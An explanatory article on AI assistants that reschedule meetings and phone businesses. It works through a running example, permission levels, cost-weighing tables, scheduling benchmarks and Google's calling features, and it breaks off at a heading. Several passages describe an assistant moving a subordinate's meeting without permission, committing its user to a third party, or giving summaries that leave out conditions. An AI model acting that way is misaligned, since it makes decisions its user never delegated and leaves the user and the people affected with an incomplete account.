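# AI assistants that answer calls and reschedule meetings: how they work, how they fail, and what a person should still approve

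## What these assistants are and how they work

An AI assistant for calls and calendars can change a calendar, send messages or speak on the phone for somebody, as well as give advice. Most are built on a large language model, a program that reads and writes ordinary language. The person the assistant acts for is the user, and anyone else its actions affect, such as a caller, a colleague invited to a meeting or a business it phones, is a third party. Secretaries have long done this work, and it takes judgment even though it looks clerical. Whoever moves a meeting decides whose plans have to change and what the other people are told about it. An assistant that moves meetings without asking makes those decisions in the user's name.

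### From booking links to assistants that act

The phrase "AI scheduling assistant" covers products with little in common. Resident's *The 9 Best AI Scheduling Assistants in 2026, by Job* (2026), a promotional buyer's guide, sorts them into tools that book meetings with other people and tools that plan the user's own day. That grouping helps shoppers, but sorting the tools by how much they decide is more useful for working out which decisions are left to the user.

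With a booking link, the user marks the hours when she will take meetings, the software posts the free ones on a web page, and a guest picks one. The software doesn't choose the time or move existing meetings.

A user can ask an advisory chatbot which of two meetings to postpone, but she has to make the change herself, so bad advice does no harm unless she follows it. It takes little to turn such a chatbot into an assistant. In August 2025, Google connected its calendar to Gemini Live, a chatbot that people talk to aloud, so users could ask it to add or modify events during a conversation (Google, 2025).

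Rule-based calendar tools act without asking, but only in ways the user has set beforehand, so she can predict the result even if she dislikes it. Google's *Events*, a reference page for developers, lists three settings for "focus time", a block that a user reserves for her own work. The calendar can decline none of the invitations that overlap the block, all of them, or only the new ones. Microsoft Outlook goes further and moves one-to-one meetings to the nearest acceptable free time when a conflict comes up.

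An assistant that acts by itself handles cases for which nobody has written a rule, such as a client calling to say they would prefer Thursday. It reads a message in ordinary language, works out what the sender wants and picks a response. This flexibility is its appeal, but it also means that the user cannot list in advance what the assistant will do. Real products can fit more than one of these categories. Calendly, still mainly a booking link, now has an assistant that negotiates times by email, according to Resident.

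### On the phone

Phone software covers a similar range. Call-screening software asks for the caller's name and reason for calling, then shows the answer to the user, who decides whether to pick up. Message-taking software records what the caller wants and gives the user a transcript or summary. In both cases, the user still makes all the important decisions.

Some assistants both answer calls and book appointments. IntelliNode's *Build an AI Receptionist* (2026), a software maker's tutorial, covers a phone agent for a clinic, a plumber or a hotel that quotes prices and hours from the business's own documents, books appointments and takes messages. The caller hangs up with an appointment that the business has committed to before any of its staff know about it.

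Other assistants place calls. The user of Superagent, a product of the company Base44, states a goal and gives some context; the agent then rings a business, asks its questions, works through the phone menu, tries again later if nobody answers, and sends back a summary. It can also take calls from contacts whom the user trusts. (This is the company's own account, which TechRadar's *‘Hi, it’s AI speaking’* drew from a press release.)

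An assistant has little time to decide during a live call. A voicemail can wait an hour while the user thinks it over, but a receptionist who has just offered the last slot on Tuesday expects an answer immediately, so the assistant must accept, refuse or politely stall.

By late 2026 consumers can get most of this, some of it for free. Google's Tasks feature in Gemini, which can phone businesses, became free in six countries in November (Steele, 2026, *Gemini can now handle task requests for free*), although its newest features are launching first in the United States (Woodward, 2026, *Put Gemini to work for you*). Meta's agent, Muse, places calls for paying subscribers (Engadget, 2026, *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf*). The market is also unstable. Clockwise, a calendar tool that protected focus time, shut down in March.

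### Dana, Sam and the voicemail

Dana has a call with a client on Friday at 10:00. The client's office leaves a voicemail asking to move the call to Thursday at 15:00. Dana has her weekly one-to-one with Sam, who reports to her, at that time, and she has already postponed this week's meeting once. She set up both events herself. Her AI assistant receives the voicemail before she does, and it can change anything in her calendar and send messages for her.

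### The loop

An assistant handles such a message in a loop. It reads the message, works out the request, checks the calendar, chooses a response, carries it out and reports back. *ScheduleMe* (Wijerathne, Nimasha and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system in which these steps are easy to see. One component, the supervisor, talks to the user. Four others check the calendar and create, edit or delete events. The supervisor has instructions to pass a task on only when it has all the information required, and to ask follow-up questions one at a time until it does. When the task is done, the supervisor tells the user the outcome, and the updated calendar appears next to the conversation.

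The researchers tried the system on 120 commands in six languages. It created 29 of 30 events correctly but edited only 20 of 30 correctly, and every failure was outside English. They used a small, older model and only five commands per task in each language, so the figures are weak evidence about current products. The design is more informative. For a new event, "required information" means a title, a date and a time, and the supervisor's instructions don't cover anyone other than the user. That is reasonable when the user is speaking. In Dana's case the request comes from a third party, so her assistant could have all the required information for a change it should not make.

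A language model by itself only produces text. To change anything, it makes a tool call, which is a structured request for other software to do something. Google's *MCP Reference* describes a server that connects the model to Google's calendar through a set of tools, each of which performs one action. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is an open standard for connecting AI applications to other software. Google released a preview of this server to developers in April 2026 and, from 11 November, refuses requests from any application whose developer has not marked it as an AI agent.

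Suppose Dana's assistant uses these tools, one of which suggests meeting times. The assistant supplies email addresses and a period to search, and by default gets back up to five free slots of at least half an hour. According to Google's *MCP Tools Reference*, the search leaves out anyone whose calendar it cannot read and returns those names in a separate list. Dana's assistant probably cannot read the client's calendar, so a slot returned as free has been checked only for Dana and Sam. The tool also accepts preferences, such as a starting hour or no weekends, which help rank the options but do not by themselves give the assistant permission to act.

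The search will not offer Thursday at 15:00, because Sam's meeting fills it. So if Sam's meeting moves, the idea comes from the model.

Carrying it out takes two changes and perhaps a message. The tool that updates an event changes only the fields the assistant sets, so a new start and end time are enough. The tool that creates events emails every attendee by default, according to Google's *MCP Tools Reference*. If the assistant deleted Sam's meeting and created a new one instead, Sam would get an email even if the assistant had not planned to send one.

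An assistant may ask for confirmation, a yes or no from the user, before an action takes effect. Google attaches hints to its tools, such as whether a tool only reads data or can destroy it, and the maker of an assistant can use these hints to decide when it should ask. But a hint applies to every use of a tool, so an assistant that relied on hints alone would ask both before moving a reminder to buy milk and before moving Sam's meeting a second time, or would ask in neither case.

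### What the calendar allows

A calendar event has an owner. In *iCalendar Transport-Independent Interoperability Protocol (iTIP)* (Daboo, 2009), the internet standard for exchanging invitations between different calendar programs, the owner is called the organiser and has complete control over the master copy. Attendees can accept, decline or send a counter-proposal. CalConnect (2024), a consortium for calendar standards, has since issued a replacement text that defines the organiser in the same way. Google's calendar works similarly. An invitation puts a copy of the event on the guest's calendar, but guests cannot modify the event itself unless the organiser allows it.

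Since Dana organises both events, her assistant can move them without anybody's agreement. Sam and the client can only decline afterwards. If the client's office had set up the Friday call, the assistant could only have proposed moving it to Thursday, and the office would more naturally have sent a changed invitation than a voicemail. The standard also has an optional field for showing that someone acted on behalf of the organiser. Daboo had human assistants in mind, but the field would work equally well for letting Sam know that Dana did not move the meeting herself.

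People viewing someone else's calendar often see only free/busy information, which shows whether a time is taken but not why. This protects privacy, but it also makes a one-to-one meeting that has already been postponed once look the same as a haircut appointment.

Access rights determine what an assistant can technically do. Google lets a calendar's owner give another account no access, free/busy information only, permission to read events, permission to read and change events, or full control. In July 2026 it added a level that allows changes to ordinary events but shows private ones as busy blocks. An assistant with its own account could work under one of these levels. An assistant that signs in as Dana can use her own rights, within the limits she accepts when she connects it.

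None of these levels distinguishes between client calls and meetings with people who report to Dana. She could mark every one-to-one as private and give the assistant the July level, but then it could neither change those meetings nor read them. Access therefore needs to be distinguished from permission, which is what the user has allowed the assistant to do, either once or as a standing rule. Dana may have given the assistant access that lets it move Sam's meeting without ever having told it that it may.

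Recurring events add another source of error. A weekly meeting is a single series with a repeat rule, and each week's occurrence has its own identifier. If an assistant should move only this Thursday's meeting with Sam but uses the series identifier, it changes the meeting time for every week from now on. An occurrence that has been moved keeps its original start time, so the assistant can find out that Sam's meeting has already shifted once, but the calendar doesn't record how Sam reacted.

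Time zones can also cause errors. In its instructions for the tool that creates events, Google asks for local time without a time zone unless the user has stated one, and the server then applies the user's own. If the client's office is abroad and means 15:00 there, an assistant that handled the voicemail the same way would schedule the call for 15:00 Dana's time. Nothing in her calendar would look wrong until one side dialled in and found no one there.

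### The decisions inside one voicemail

"Move Friday's call to Thursday at three" sounds like one instruction. An assistant that simply does it has settled all of the following:

1. Whether to believe the caller. A voicemail comes with a name and a number, and neither proves that the client wants the change. The transcript may also be wrong: "Thursday" and "Tuesday" are easy to confuse on a bad line.
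2. Whether to accept. The client's office has made a request, and Dana is free to refuse it or to offer another time. Perhaps she put the call on Friday because the figures arrive on Thursday night.
3. Whether Sam gives way, and if so, where Sam's meeting goes. An empty slot next week may suit both calendars and still be a poor answer for someone who has waited since the first postponement.
4. What each person is told. The client's office could hear "yes", or that Dana will confirm by tonight. Sam could get a bare change of time or a reason, and the reason might name a client whom Sam has no need to know about. Dana could read that her client call has moved, or that it has moved at Sam's expense.

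The delegation boundary separates what the assistant may decide alone from what it must bring to Dana, and it can fall between any two of these decisions. For example, Dana might let the assistant check the number against her contacts and tell the office that she has the message, but make the other decisions herself. A transfer of control happens when the assistant hands her a decision or she hands it back.

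The fourth decision can commit her even if she took no part in it. If the assistant tells the client's office that Thursday is fine, the office will rely on that. The legal concept for such cases is apparent authority, the power to bind someone that arises when a third party reasonably believes, based on that person's conduct, that they granted it.

It also matters whether Dana can undo an action afterwards. An action is reversible if somebody can easily undo its effects, including those on other people. Moving Sam's meeting may not be fully reversible, because one more tool call restores Thursday at 15:00 on the calendar, but by then Sam may have read that the meeting is off again.

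## Deciding which meeting gives way

To move a meeting, an assistant has to work out which arrangements are possible and then choose the best one. Software has been good at finding possible times for decades. Choosing the best is harder, because somebody has to decide whose inconvenience counts and how much weight each person's gets.

### From a clash to a change

Two events clash if each starts before the other ends. A calendar program can check this for events already on the calendar, but the client's request isn't an event yet. Dana's assistant has to treat it as one, say an hour-long call on Thursday at 15:00, before the program can detect the overlap with Sam's one-to-one.

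The assistant then separates hard constraints from preferences. A hard constraint rules a time out completely. For example, Dana can't be in two calls at once. She also likes to keep Friday mornings quiet, but this is a preference, and she would give one up for a good reason. An assistant that treats the quiet morning as a hard constraint will reject a slot she would have accepted. If it treats her school run as a preference, it will schedule a meeting during it the first time an important client calls.

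Next the assistant lists the slots that remain, and it has to search the calendar as it would look after the move. If the client call leaves Friday at 10:00, Dana becomes free at that hour, and Sam could have it. It is easy to search her current calendar by mistake and miss this slot, because the client call still fills it.

Sometimes no slot meets every condition. PTIME, a scheduling agent that the research institute SRI International built in the 2000s, could then relax the request by suggesting another time or place, or a meeting without one of the participants. *Deploying a Personalized Time Management Agent* (Berry, Conley and colleagues, 2006) describes PTIME as part of a larger assistant called CALO.

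After scoring the options and picking one, the assistant makes the changes. If the client call moves to Thursday but the change to Sam's meeting fails, Dana is double-booked. A careful assistant therefore checks that both changes are still possible just before it makes either. It writes to people only after both have gone through.

### Whose inconvenience counts

Suppose the assistant has found three possible answers to the voicemail:

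- **Postpone.** The client gets Thursday at 15:00, and Sam's one-to-one moves to Monday at 11:00, the first hour next week when Dana and Sam are both free.
- **Swap.** The client gets Thursday at 15:00, and Sam gets the client's old slot on Friday at 10:00. Sam has a project review with two colleagues then, which would have to move.
- **Counter-offer.** The assistant offers the client Thursday at 16:00, and Sam's meeting stays where it is.

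To compare the options, the assistant estimates how much trouble each one causes each person, multiplies each estimate by that person's weight and adds up the results. The estimates below are invented and run from 0 for no trouble to 10 for a great deal. Each of the two colleagues has an estimate of 3. In the three columns on the right, everyone named has a weight of 1 and everyone else has a weight of 0.

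| | Dana | Client | Sam | Sam's colleagues | Total: Dana only | Total: Dana, client, Sam | Total: everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postpone | 1 | 0 | 8 | 0 | **1** | 9 | 9 |
| Swap | 2 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 2 | **5** | 11 |
| Counter-offer | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | **6** |

If the assistant counts only Dana's convenience, it postpones Sam. If it also counts the client's and Sam's, it swaps the meetings, and if it counts Sam's colleagues' as well, it makes the client a counter-offer. An assistant that counts only Dana's convenience leaves Sam's eight points out of the sum instead of weighing them against her two, so nothing in its reasoning will look wrong to Dana if she reads it afterwards.

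Dana may reasonably think that Sam should count for less than she does. With everyone included, postponing beats the counter-offer if Sam's weight *w* is below five-eighths, since 1 + 8*w* is then less than 6. But the result is just as sensitive to the meeting's history. If Dana had not already postponed it once, waiting until Monday might count as 4 for Sam instead of 8, and postponing would win with a total of 5.

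Adding up costs also assumes that they are independent, and often they aren't. Sam might not mind a second postponement to later the same day, or a first postponement to next week, but a second postponement that moves the meeting to next week could bother Sam more than the sum of the two costs suggests. Berry, Gervasio and colleagues ran into this problem when building PTIME. *A Preference Model for Over-Constrained Meeting Requests* describes the formula they used, a 2-order Choquet integral, which has a term for each pair of criteria as well as a weight for each criterion. With this formula, the system has to learn more numbers from the user.

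The swap shows how one move can force others. To take the Friday slot, Sam has to move the project review, which may create a clash for each of the two colleagues. Dana's assistant can't see this if it has only free/busy information for Sam. A simple safeguard is to rule out any option that displaces more than one existing meeting unless the people affected have agreed.

### How Outlook avoids the weighing

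Microsoft offers two features that move or answer meetings for the user, and neither does a calculation like the one above.

In Outlook, the user can let the AI assistant Copilot reschedule a particular event or series automatically, and can enter the days and times to which Copilot may move it. According to Microsoft, Copilot then moves the event only if she accepts or schedules another at the same time. So the user still decides which meeting gives way, by marking one as movable and putting another in its place. Copilot chooses only the new time, taking the nearest free one within the hours she entered.

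Copilot automatically reschedules only personal appointments and one-to-ones, so each move directly affects at most one other person. If the user adds a second attendee, Copilot stops managing the meeting and notifies her. The user can set acceptable hours to protect her evenings, but the attendee can't. If the attendee declines, Copilot stops rescheduling the meeting, because it can't tell whether the attendee wants another time or no meeting at all. It ignores clashes with events marked as tentative, so a firm meeting doesn't move for one that may never happen. It also doesn't reschedule meetings on shared calendars, where other people may rely on the entries. After five automatic moves it stops, because a meeting moved that often is probably not a priority. The user can follow all this in Outlook's notifications.

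These limits would do little for Sam. The limit of five counts only automatic moves, so Dana's own postponement wouldn't count toward it. Sam would get an ordinary update, as if Dana had changed the time in person. Microsoft says it is thinking about how to improve this. If Sam accepts the new time and it conflicts with an appointment that Sam has marked as movable, Sam's own Copilot could then move that appointment too.

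The voicemail alone would not make Copilot move Sam's meeting, because someone would first have to put the client call on the calendar for Thursday at 15:00. If Dana adds it, she has chosen the client over Sam. If another assistant adds it for her, Copilot may still move Sam's meeting, but without the main protection in Microsoft's design, which is that a person chooses which meeting takes priority.

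The second feature, added in 2026, handles invitations. The user writes a rule in ordinary language, such as "always accept meetings from my manager if my calendar is free". Copilot shows her the rule and saves it when she approves. According to Microsoft's *Calendar Instructions in Outlook and Copilot*, rules can accept or decline invitations, remove cancelled meetings, or "follow" a meeting. Following tells the organiser that the user is interested but leaves her time free, and she can ask for a recap afterwards.

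Microsoft's *Proactively RSVP to meetings and remove canceled meetings in Outlook* put the worldwide release between late January and early March. In late April the company began a further release to Frontier, its early-access programme. Microsoft (2026) told administrators that in this release Copilot acts only after the user has selected "Allow Actions", respects their working hours and works only in their own calendar. A history lists what Copilot has accepted, followed, declined and deleted, with an explanation for each action.

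These rules allow only what an invited person may already do. The feature doesn't change meeting times, so it can't start a chain of moves, and an organiser who gets an automatic refusal can still write to the user and argue. The confirmation lets the user catch a rule that Copilot has misunderstood. She can also catch a rule she wrote badly by checking the history, but this only helps if she does so before the meeting she would miss.

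The rules don't compare two meetings on their merits. One of Microsoft's example rules declines every meeting that conflicts with an existing one, so whichever meeting was booked first stays on the calendar. Had the client's office sent an invitation instead of leaving a voicemail, this rule would have declined it and kept Sam's meeting. Dana might approve of that result, though nobody would have considered which meeting mattered more.

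A user can make a meeting movable with a single sentence. Topedia's *Agentic Outlook Calendar capabilities in Microsoft 365 Copilot* includes a sample instruction from Microsoft for Copilot to schedule a weekly one-to-one with the user's manager and reschedule it when conflicts occur. The user in that example is in Sam's position, and she has chosen her own meeting with her manager as the one to move.

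### Learning what the user cares about

Rules work only for users who write them, and few people could write down how they choose between meetings. An assistant could instead infer a user's priorities from her past decisions.

Researchers have been building assistants that learn scheduling preferences since the early 1990s, when Tom Mitchell and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built the Calendar Apprentice. It suggested a day, time, place and length for each new meeting, recorded what the user finally entered, and learned rules from the difference. Over about five years of use, combined across its users, it learned several thousand rules. Because it only made suggestions, the user had to correct its wrong guesses, but they didn't affect anyone else.

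*PEARL* (Li, Kim and colleagues, January 2026) introduces a harder test, CalConflictBench, in which the model has to choose between meetings. It tests whether language models can learn a person's priorities over a year of clashes. Li, Kim and colleagues interviewed people in research laboratories and technology companies and studied real calendars. For each job, they listed the usual meetings and a set of weighted priorities, such as deadlines or duties towards staff. From these they generated year-long calendars for invented people and inserted clashes, each with one right answer that follows from the person's priorities. Two annotators checked every case independently, and a third settled their disagreements.

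The test uses ten of these people, from two invented organisations, and 104 decisions for each. For each decision, the model gets up to five clashing events with their times, attendees and descriptions, along with the organisation chart and the state of the calendar. It must accept exactly one event, decline the others and rank them all. It is never given the priorities, but each new prompt includes up to 20 earlier clashes and what the person chose, as feedback.

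With five clashing events, a model that guessed at random would be wrong 80% of the time. GPT-5 and the open model Qwen3-30B-Think were each wrong in 35% of their decisions over the year, or about 36 out of 104. Gemini 2.5 Flash was wrong in 38%, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B in 65%. One small model got every decision wrong, but Li and colleagues counted invalid answers as errors, so this was probably due more to its formatting than its judgment.

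GPT-5's rankings give an estimate of how far off it was. The score for a ranking is 1 − *p*/(*M* − 1), where *M* is the number of events and *p* is how many the model placed above the right one. GPT-5 averaged 0.83, so *p* averaged about 0.7. If GPT-5 always accepted the event it ranked first, *p* was 0 in the 65% of cases it got right and therefore averaged about 2 in the rest. A typical error therefore put the right event third out of five, so offering the user the top two would often not have helped.

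The models improved little with experience. Li and colleagues measured the relative change in each model's error rate from the first quarter of the year to the last. GPT-5's error rate fell by 9%. The best of the eleven base models had a 16% fall, and four got slightly worse. With a prompting method that had the model restate earlier cases before deciding, the error rate rose by 16%.

The set-up may explain part of this. A model that sees at most 20 earlier clashes has no more information at the hundredth decision than at the thirtieth, so we shouldn't expect it to keep improving unless it can store information from earlier decisions. But a lack of history doesn't seem to be the main problem. For one model, Qwen3-8B, increasing the history from 1 clash to as many as 20 brought no consistent gain.

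One of the errors seems to come from a wrong assumption about the world. A person had a doctor's appointment at the same time as a meeting about a moderately serious technical fault. GPT-5 kept the appointment, but Qwen3-32B chose the meeting on the incorrect assumption that medical visits are generally easy to reschedule. It therefore treated a nearly fixed commitment as a mild preference. An assistant makes the same kind of mistake if it underestimates the consequences of postponing Sam a second time.

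### A list of priorities and the training to use it

Li and colleagues then trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, with a method called PEARL. PEARL gives the model a list, the Strategy Hub, with room for ten short notes about what the user seems to value. The list is empty at the start of the year. At each clash, the model can read and rewrite the notes before it decides. For Dana, a note might be "client calls beat internal meetings, except one-to-ones that have already slipped". The user could read and correct such a note, unlike a preference buried in a long record of past decisions.

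Access to the list was not enough by itself. The model also needed reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which it tries many answers and those that earn a reward become more likely. PEARL rewards four things in each decision: giving a valid answer, accepting the right event, ranking that event near the top, and using the list. The rewards for valid answers and right decisions keep a fixed weight, while the other two change as the series goes on. At decision *t* out of *N*, the weights are

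- ranking: 0.5 × *t*/*N*
- using the list: 0.5 × (1 − *t*/*N*)

Early in the series, when the model knows little about the user, it gets more reward from taking notes, and later it gets more from ranking well. The reward for using the list doesn't depend on whether a note is true, so a false note brings as much reward as a true one at first and reduces the model's reward only later, when it leads to wrong decisions.

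The training also accounts for early decisions being harder. The model works through the same series of clashes eight times, and the training compares its rewards from each clash onwards only with those from the same clash onwards in the other attempts. Otherwise a good early decision could look bad next to an easy late one.

The results, together with those of the larger models, were as follows.

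| Model | Error rate over 104 decisions | Fall in errors, first to last quarter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.35 | 0.092 |
| Qwen3-30B-Think | 0.35 | 0.161 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.45 | −0.029 |
| Qwen3-4B with the list, untrained | 0.41 | 0.048 |
| Qwen3-4B trained on right answers | 0.27 | 0.325 |
| Qwen3-4B with PEARL | 0.12 | 0.761 |

So a model small enough to run on a good laptop went from 47 errors a year to about 12, a third as many as GPT-5 made. That is impressive, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because GPT-5 had no training on this task. The training data came from forty invented people, all produced by the same generator, and Li and colleagues split their pooled calendars at random into training and validation sets. The small model could therefore have learned how the generator ranks meetings for a laboratory head or an engineer, which would help it in the test but wouldn't help Dana.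 Ordinary training on right answers, one clash at a time, already cut the error rate from 45% to 27%, and some of that gain probably came from learning the generator's rankings. PEARL's steep improvement during the year is harder to explain this way, because knowledge of the generator would help from the first clash onwards.

It is also uncertain how well these numbers apply to real users. The invented people follow rules tied to their jobs, but Li and colleagues point out that real decisions also depend on tiredness, stress and friction between colleagues, which a calendar doesn't record. The model is also told what the person wanted after every clash, whereas Dana may put up with a poor choice and never mention it.

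The format also allows exactly one right answer. In the published example, a doctoral student has five events in the same afternoon. The right answer is to attend an eight-minute equipment check that ends at 14:40, which means declining a reading group that runs from 14:38 to 15:44. A real student would do the check and arrive at the reading group two minutes late. The format doesn't allow this or moving one of the events, so it tests which meeting to keep but not when to reschedule the others.

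The model also can't ask the user. An assistant that was unsure about a third of its decisions could still be useful if it knew which ones they were and referred them to the user. The error rates don't show whether GPT-5 could have done that, but they are a reason not to let it choose between five meetings without checking, based on past behaviour alone.

### Newer models with the priorities given

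Nobody seems to have published CalConflictBench results for newer models. When Li and colleagues presented the work at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in July 2026, the main figures were the same. Two other tests from 2026 use newer models, but they supply the priorities, so the model only has to act on them.

In Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, an assistant gets a value between 0 and 1 for each slot in the user's day. Another agent then asks for a meeting at a time when the user is busy, and the two negotiate for up to ten rounds. At least three slots are free for both. The assistant scores 1 if they settle on the user's favourite of the shared free slots, and 0 if they settle on the one that suits the other side best. The models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, booked nearly every meeting but scored below 0.5 on average. Explicit instructions to check every source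 and push for the best result raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.21. Microsoft also reports a more lenient measure, on which every model followed a careful process and scored at least 0.5 in more than half of the calendar tasks.

These models gave way too easily, even though they had the user's preferences. But a perfect score would be a poor goal for Dana's assistant, because the test makes the best slots for the user the worst for the other side and counts only the user's side, as in the "Dana only" column above. That may be fair between strangers, but an assistant that won every negotiation with Sam would harm Dana. Microsoft concedes that a good assistant should adjust how hard it pushes to suit the relationship.

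The other test, *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026), measures the disruption to everybody. Five agents, each with a private calendar of 16 slots, had to schedule five new meetings with three participants each. To make room, an agent could move errands, at a penalty of 1 to 3 points each, or meetings already scheduled, at 1 point per participant. It had to justify every move in a sentence, and its moves took effect only if the whole set was valid. For comparison, a conventional solver found the arrangement with the lowest total penalty.

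When the costs varied, the seven models placed between 77% and 84% of their meetings. They differed far more in how much disruption they caused beyond the cheapest arrangement, from 0.24 points per game for Llama 4 Maverick to 1.49 for GPT-5.4 Mini. In early trials, models had treated costs of 1, 2 and 3 as much the same, so Zou and colleagues displayed them as 1, 10 and 100. An assistant given the table of Dana's options might make the same mistake. A simple program placed every meeting, with an excess disruption of 0.32 points. Each agent sent its cost for each slot to the agent arranging the meeting, which picked the slot with the lowest total. This is a reason to leave the arithmetic to ordinary code and use the language model to read messages and estimate the costs. However, the program works only if everyone discloses all their costs, which few people would want to do.

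GPT-5.4 Mini also spread the burden least evenly, perhaps because it rarely mentioned its own costs or constraints. They came up in only 6.3% of its messages, against 29.2% for the other models, although it offered times about as often. The instructions forbade agents to reveal their exact costs, but they could still tell the others that a slot would be hard to free. Without such hints, the other agents had little information for deciding who should move.

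In Dana's case nobody can give the hint, because Sam doesn't know that the client has called. The assistant has to get the 8 in Sam's column from Dana, or message Sam to ask before it moves anything.

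## Answering and placing calls for someone else

So far, the client's request has reached Dana's assistant as text, with the day and time spelled correctly. On the phone, the assistant has to work out the day and time from speech, and the client hears its answer before Dana knows about the request.

### One call, from dialling to the calendar

Suppose Dana prefers the counter-offer and tells her assistant to ring the client's office and propose Thursday at 16:00.

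A recorded menu may answer first. The assistant converts the recording to text, picks the option that fits its task and plays the tone for that key. If it then joins a queue, it has to distinguish a live person from the music and recorded apologies. Google offered help with these steps well before its phones could also conduct the conversation. Direct My Call displays the menu options as text, and Hold for Me waits in the queue while the user does something else. According to Google, a representative who joins the call hears a short notice about the recording, and the phone vibrates and plays a sound to alert the user.

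Once a receptionist picks up, three programs run in sequence. Speech recognition converts her words to text. A language model reads the text, along with its instructions and the conversation so far, and writes a reply. Speech synthesis then reads the reply aloud.

Some newer systems replace all three with a single speech-to-speech model, which takes in audio and produces audio. It can detect that a "yes" sounded doubtful, which a transcript would lose. But mistakes are easier to trace in the older design, because its transcript is the text the model worked from. Dana could check whether the software transcribed "Thursday" wrongly, or transcribed it correctly and then booked the wrong day. A speech-to-speech system has to produce a transcript separately, and that transcript may not match what the model took in.

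The assistant also has to judge when to speak. A receptionist who goes quiet may have finished, or she may be checking a diary. *Google Duplex* (Leviathan and Matias, 2018) points out that after "can you hold?" a pause of one second means something different from a pause of two minutes. If she interrupts, the assistant should stop talking and listen. It also has to answer quickly, because people take a long silence for a fault on the line. Gemini 4 Live, a Google model for spoken conversation released in December 2026, starts its reply after 0.39 seconds, down from more than a second, according to Mynavi News' *Google、音声AI「Gemini 4 Live」を提供開始* (2026). Developers can also set how much the model reasons, but more reasoning usually takes longer, so they may have to choose between a quick answer and a careful one.

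If the receptionist accepts 16:00, the assistant moves the event in Dana's calendar with a tool call and sends Dana a summary. It should wait for the acceptance before changing anything. If the line goes dead after the offer but before the answer, the assistant should call again or tell Dana it doesn't know whether the client accepted. If it reports that the call failed, Dana may give the slot to somebody else while the client's office is writing it down.

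Summaries can also mislead. If the receptionist said that four o'clock works if her boss's flight lands on time, a summary might list only the new time. GeekRadar's *Gemini can take a later table* (2026) recommends reading what a restaurant agreed to, because it may have offered only a place on the waiting list.

### Google Duplex

In May 2018 Google published recordings of its Duplex system calling a hair salon and a restaurant. Duplex could not hold a general conversation. Leviathan and Matias, who led the work, explained that it could talk naturally only because Google had confined it to a few narrow kinds of call and trained it thoroughly in each.

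The system's core was a recurrent neural network, an older type of model that processes a sequence one piece at a time. The network received the text from speech recognition, features of the audio, the conversation so far and details such as the service the user wanted. Google trained it on anonymised phone conversations, with a separate understanding model for each task.

Much of the engineering went into timing. When somebody said "hello?", Duplex switched to faster but less reliable models, and in extreme cases it replied without waiting for its main network. This brought the delay below a tenth of a second, but usually made the answer more hesitant. After a complicated sentence, the engineers sometimes added a delay because an instant reply sounded unnatural. Duplex also said "hmm" and "uh" while it was still processing, as people do while thinking.

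When Duplex detected that it couldn't complete a task, such as scheduling an unusually complex appointment, it signalled a human operator, who could finish it. Experienced operators also supervised Duplex in each new kind of call and corrected it during calls, until Google judged it good enough to make those calls unsupervised.

Leviathan and Matias wrote that Duplex completed most of its tasks without human help. A year later, Google told the New York Times that people placed about a quarter of the calls and stepped in during about 15% of the calls that the software began. People therefore took part in roughly 36% of all calls (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.15). Google's *Duplex is getting smarter and making life a little easier* later reported more than a million bookings, but this total doesn't show how many the software completed alone.

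An operator can understand what a receptionist said when the software has misunderstood it. But if the restaurant only has a table at 21:00, the operator knows no better than the software whether the user would want it. The user has to make that decision, either before the call or once the question comes up.

Google has since made the system more general. By 2022, according to GeekRadar, it was using LaMDA, an early large language model, on live calls, while other software tracked the conversation's progress. The current version can work from a written description of the job that includes the alternatives the user would accept. It runs entirely on Gemini 4 models, according to *Google's Gemini Can Now Phone Businesses for You* (Faisal, 2026).

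### Call for Me

In September 2026 Google released Call for Me to some American owners of its Pixel 11 phone who pay for Gemini and use a test version of the phone app. The user can ask Gemini to check whether a shop has an item, reserve a table or move an appointment. According to The Indian Express' *Google’s Gemini AI assistant can now call businesses for you*, Gemini dials from the user's own phone and number. If Dana used it, the client's office would see her number and expect to hear her voice.

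So it matters what Gemini says first. In Google's example, which Droid Life reproduces, it opens with one sentence telling a pizza shop that it is an AI assistant calling on behalf of Kristine M. with an update to her order.

Gemini may give the business the user's name and contact details. It doesn't make payments or read out card numbers. If a booking requires sensitive information, the user has to follow the transcript or join the call, according to Finance.ua's *Google розширює Gemini для дзвінків до магазинів і ресторанів*. Google also restricts calls to emergency services and sets a daily limit on calls, which it hasn't disclosed.

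Google says in Engadget's *Pixel 11's Call For Me feature begins preliminary rollout* that the user can read a live transcript and take over at any point. This gives Dana more control than reading about the call later. But it helps only while she is watching, and if she watches the whole call, the assistant saves her little besides getting through the phone menu and waiting in the queue. She also reads each sentence after Gemini has spoken it. If Gemini tells the client's office that 15:00 is fine, Dana can take over within seconds, but she will first have to withdraw the acceptance.

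### Calls in Gemini Tasks

In November Google added calls to Tasks in the Gemini app. Google Research's *How Google Duplex evolved to also call businesses for you in Gemini* presents the feature as the successor to the 2018 system. Tasks currently makes calls only in the United States.

Most of the user's control comes before the call. Gemini shows her the number it will call and the information it plans to share, and she can correct or add to the plan. When the call starts, the business hears that Google's AI assistant is calling on a recorded line. According to GeekRadar, Gemini cannot pay or give a card number over the phone, and it ends the call and reports back if the business asks for something outside the plan. The user gets a summary and a transcript afterwards. More generally, Steele reports that Tasks needs her approval before it gives out payment details or private account information.

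For Dana, the plan might be to offer Thursday at 16:00, accept anything from then until 17:00, and promise nothing else. This sets out in writing what the assistant can agree to before the call starts. It can accept 16:30, but if the receptionist insists on 15:00, it must check with Dana. That protects Sam's meeting even if Dana is in a meeting herself and can't follow the call.

The drawback is that Dana has to foresee what the office might ask. If the office can do 16:00 but only by video, and the plan doesn't mention video, Gemini may have to end the call just as the receptionist was about to agree. A second call can usually fix this, but the failure is more annoying when the business was offering its last free appointment.

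Woodward, the Google vice-president in charge of the app, said that when his minivan's engine light came on, Gemini phoned two dealerships and found a service appointment that fitted his calendar. The design suits this task because the dealerships' answers were mostly dates and times, which software can compare with a calendar, and a garage appointment is usually easy to cancel. Calling a client to move a meeting also involves dates and times, but it is harder because the client may want to know why the meeting is moving.

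### Muse

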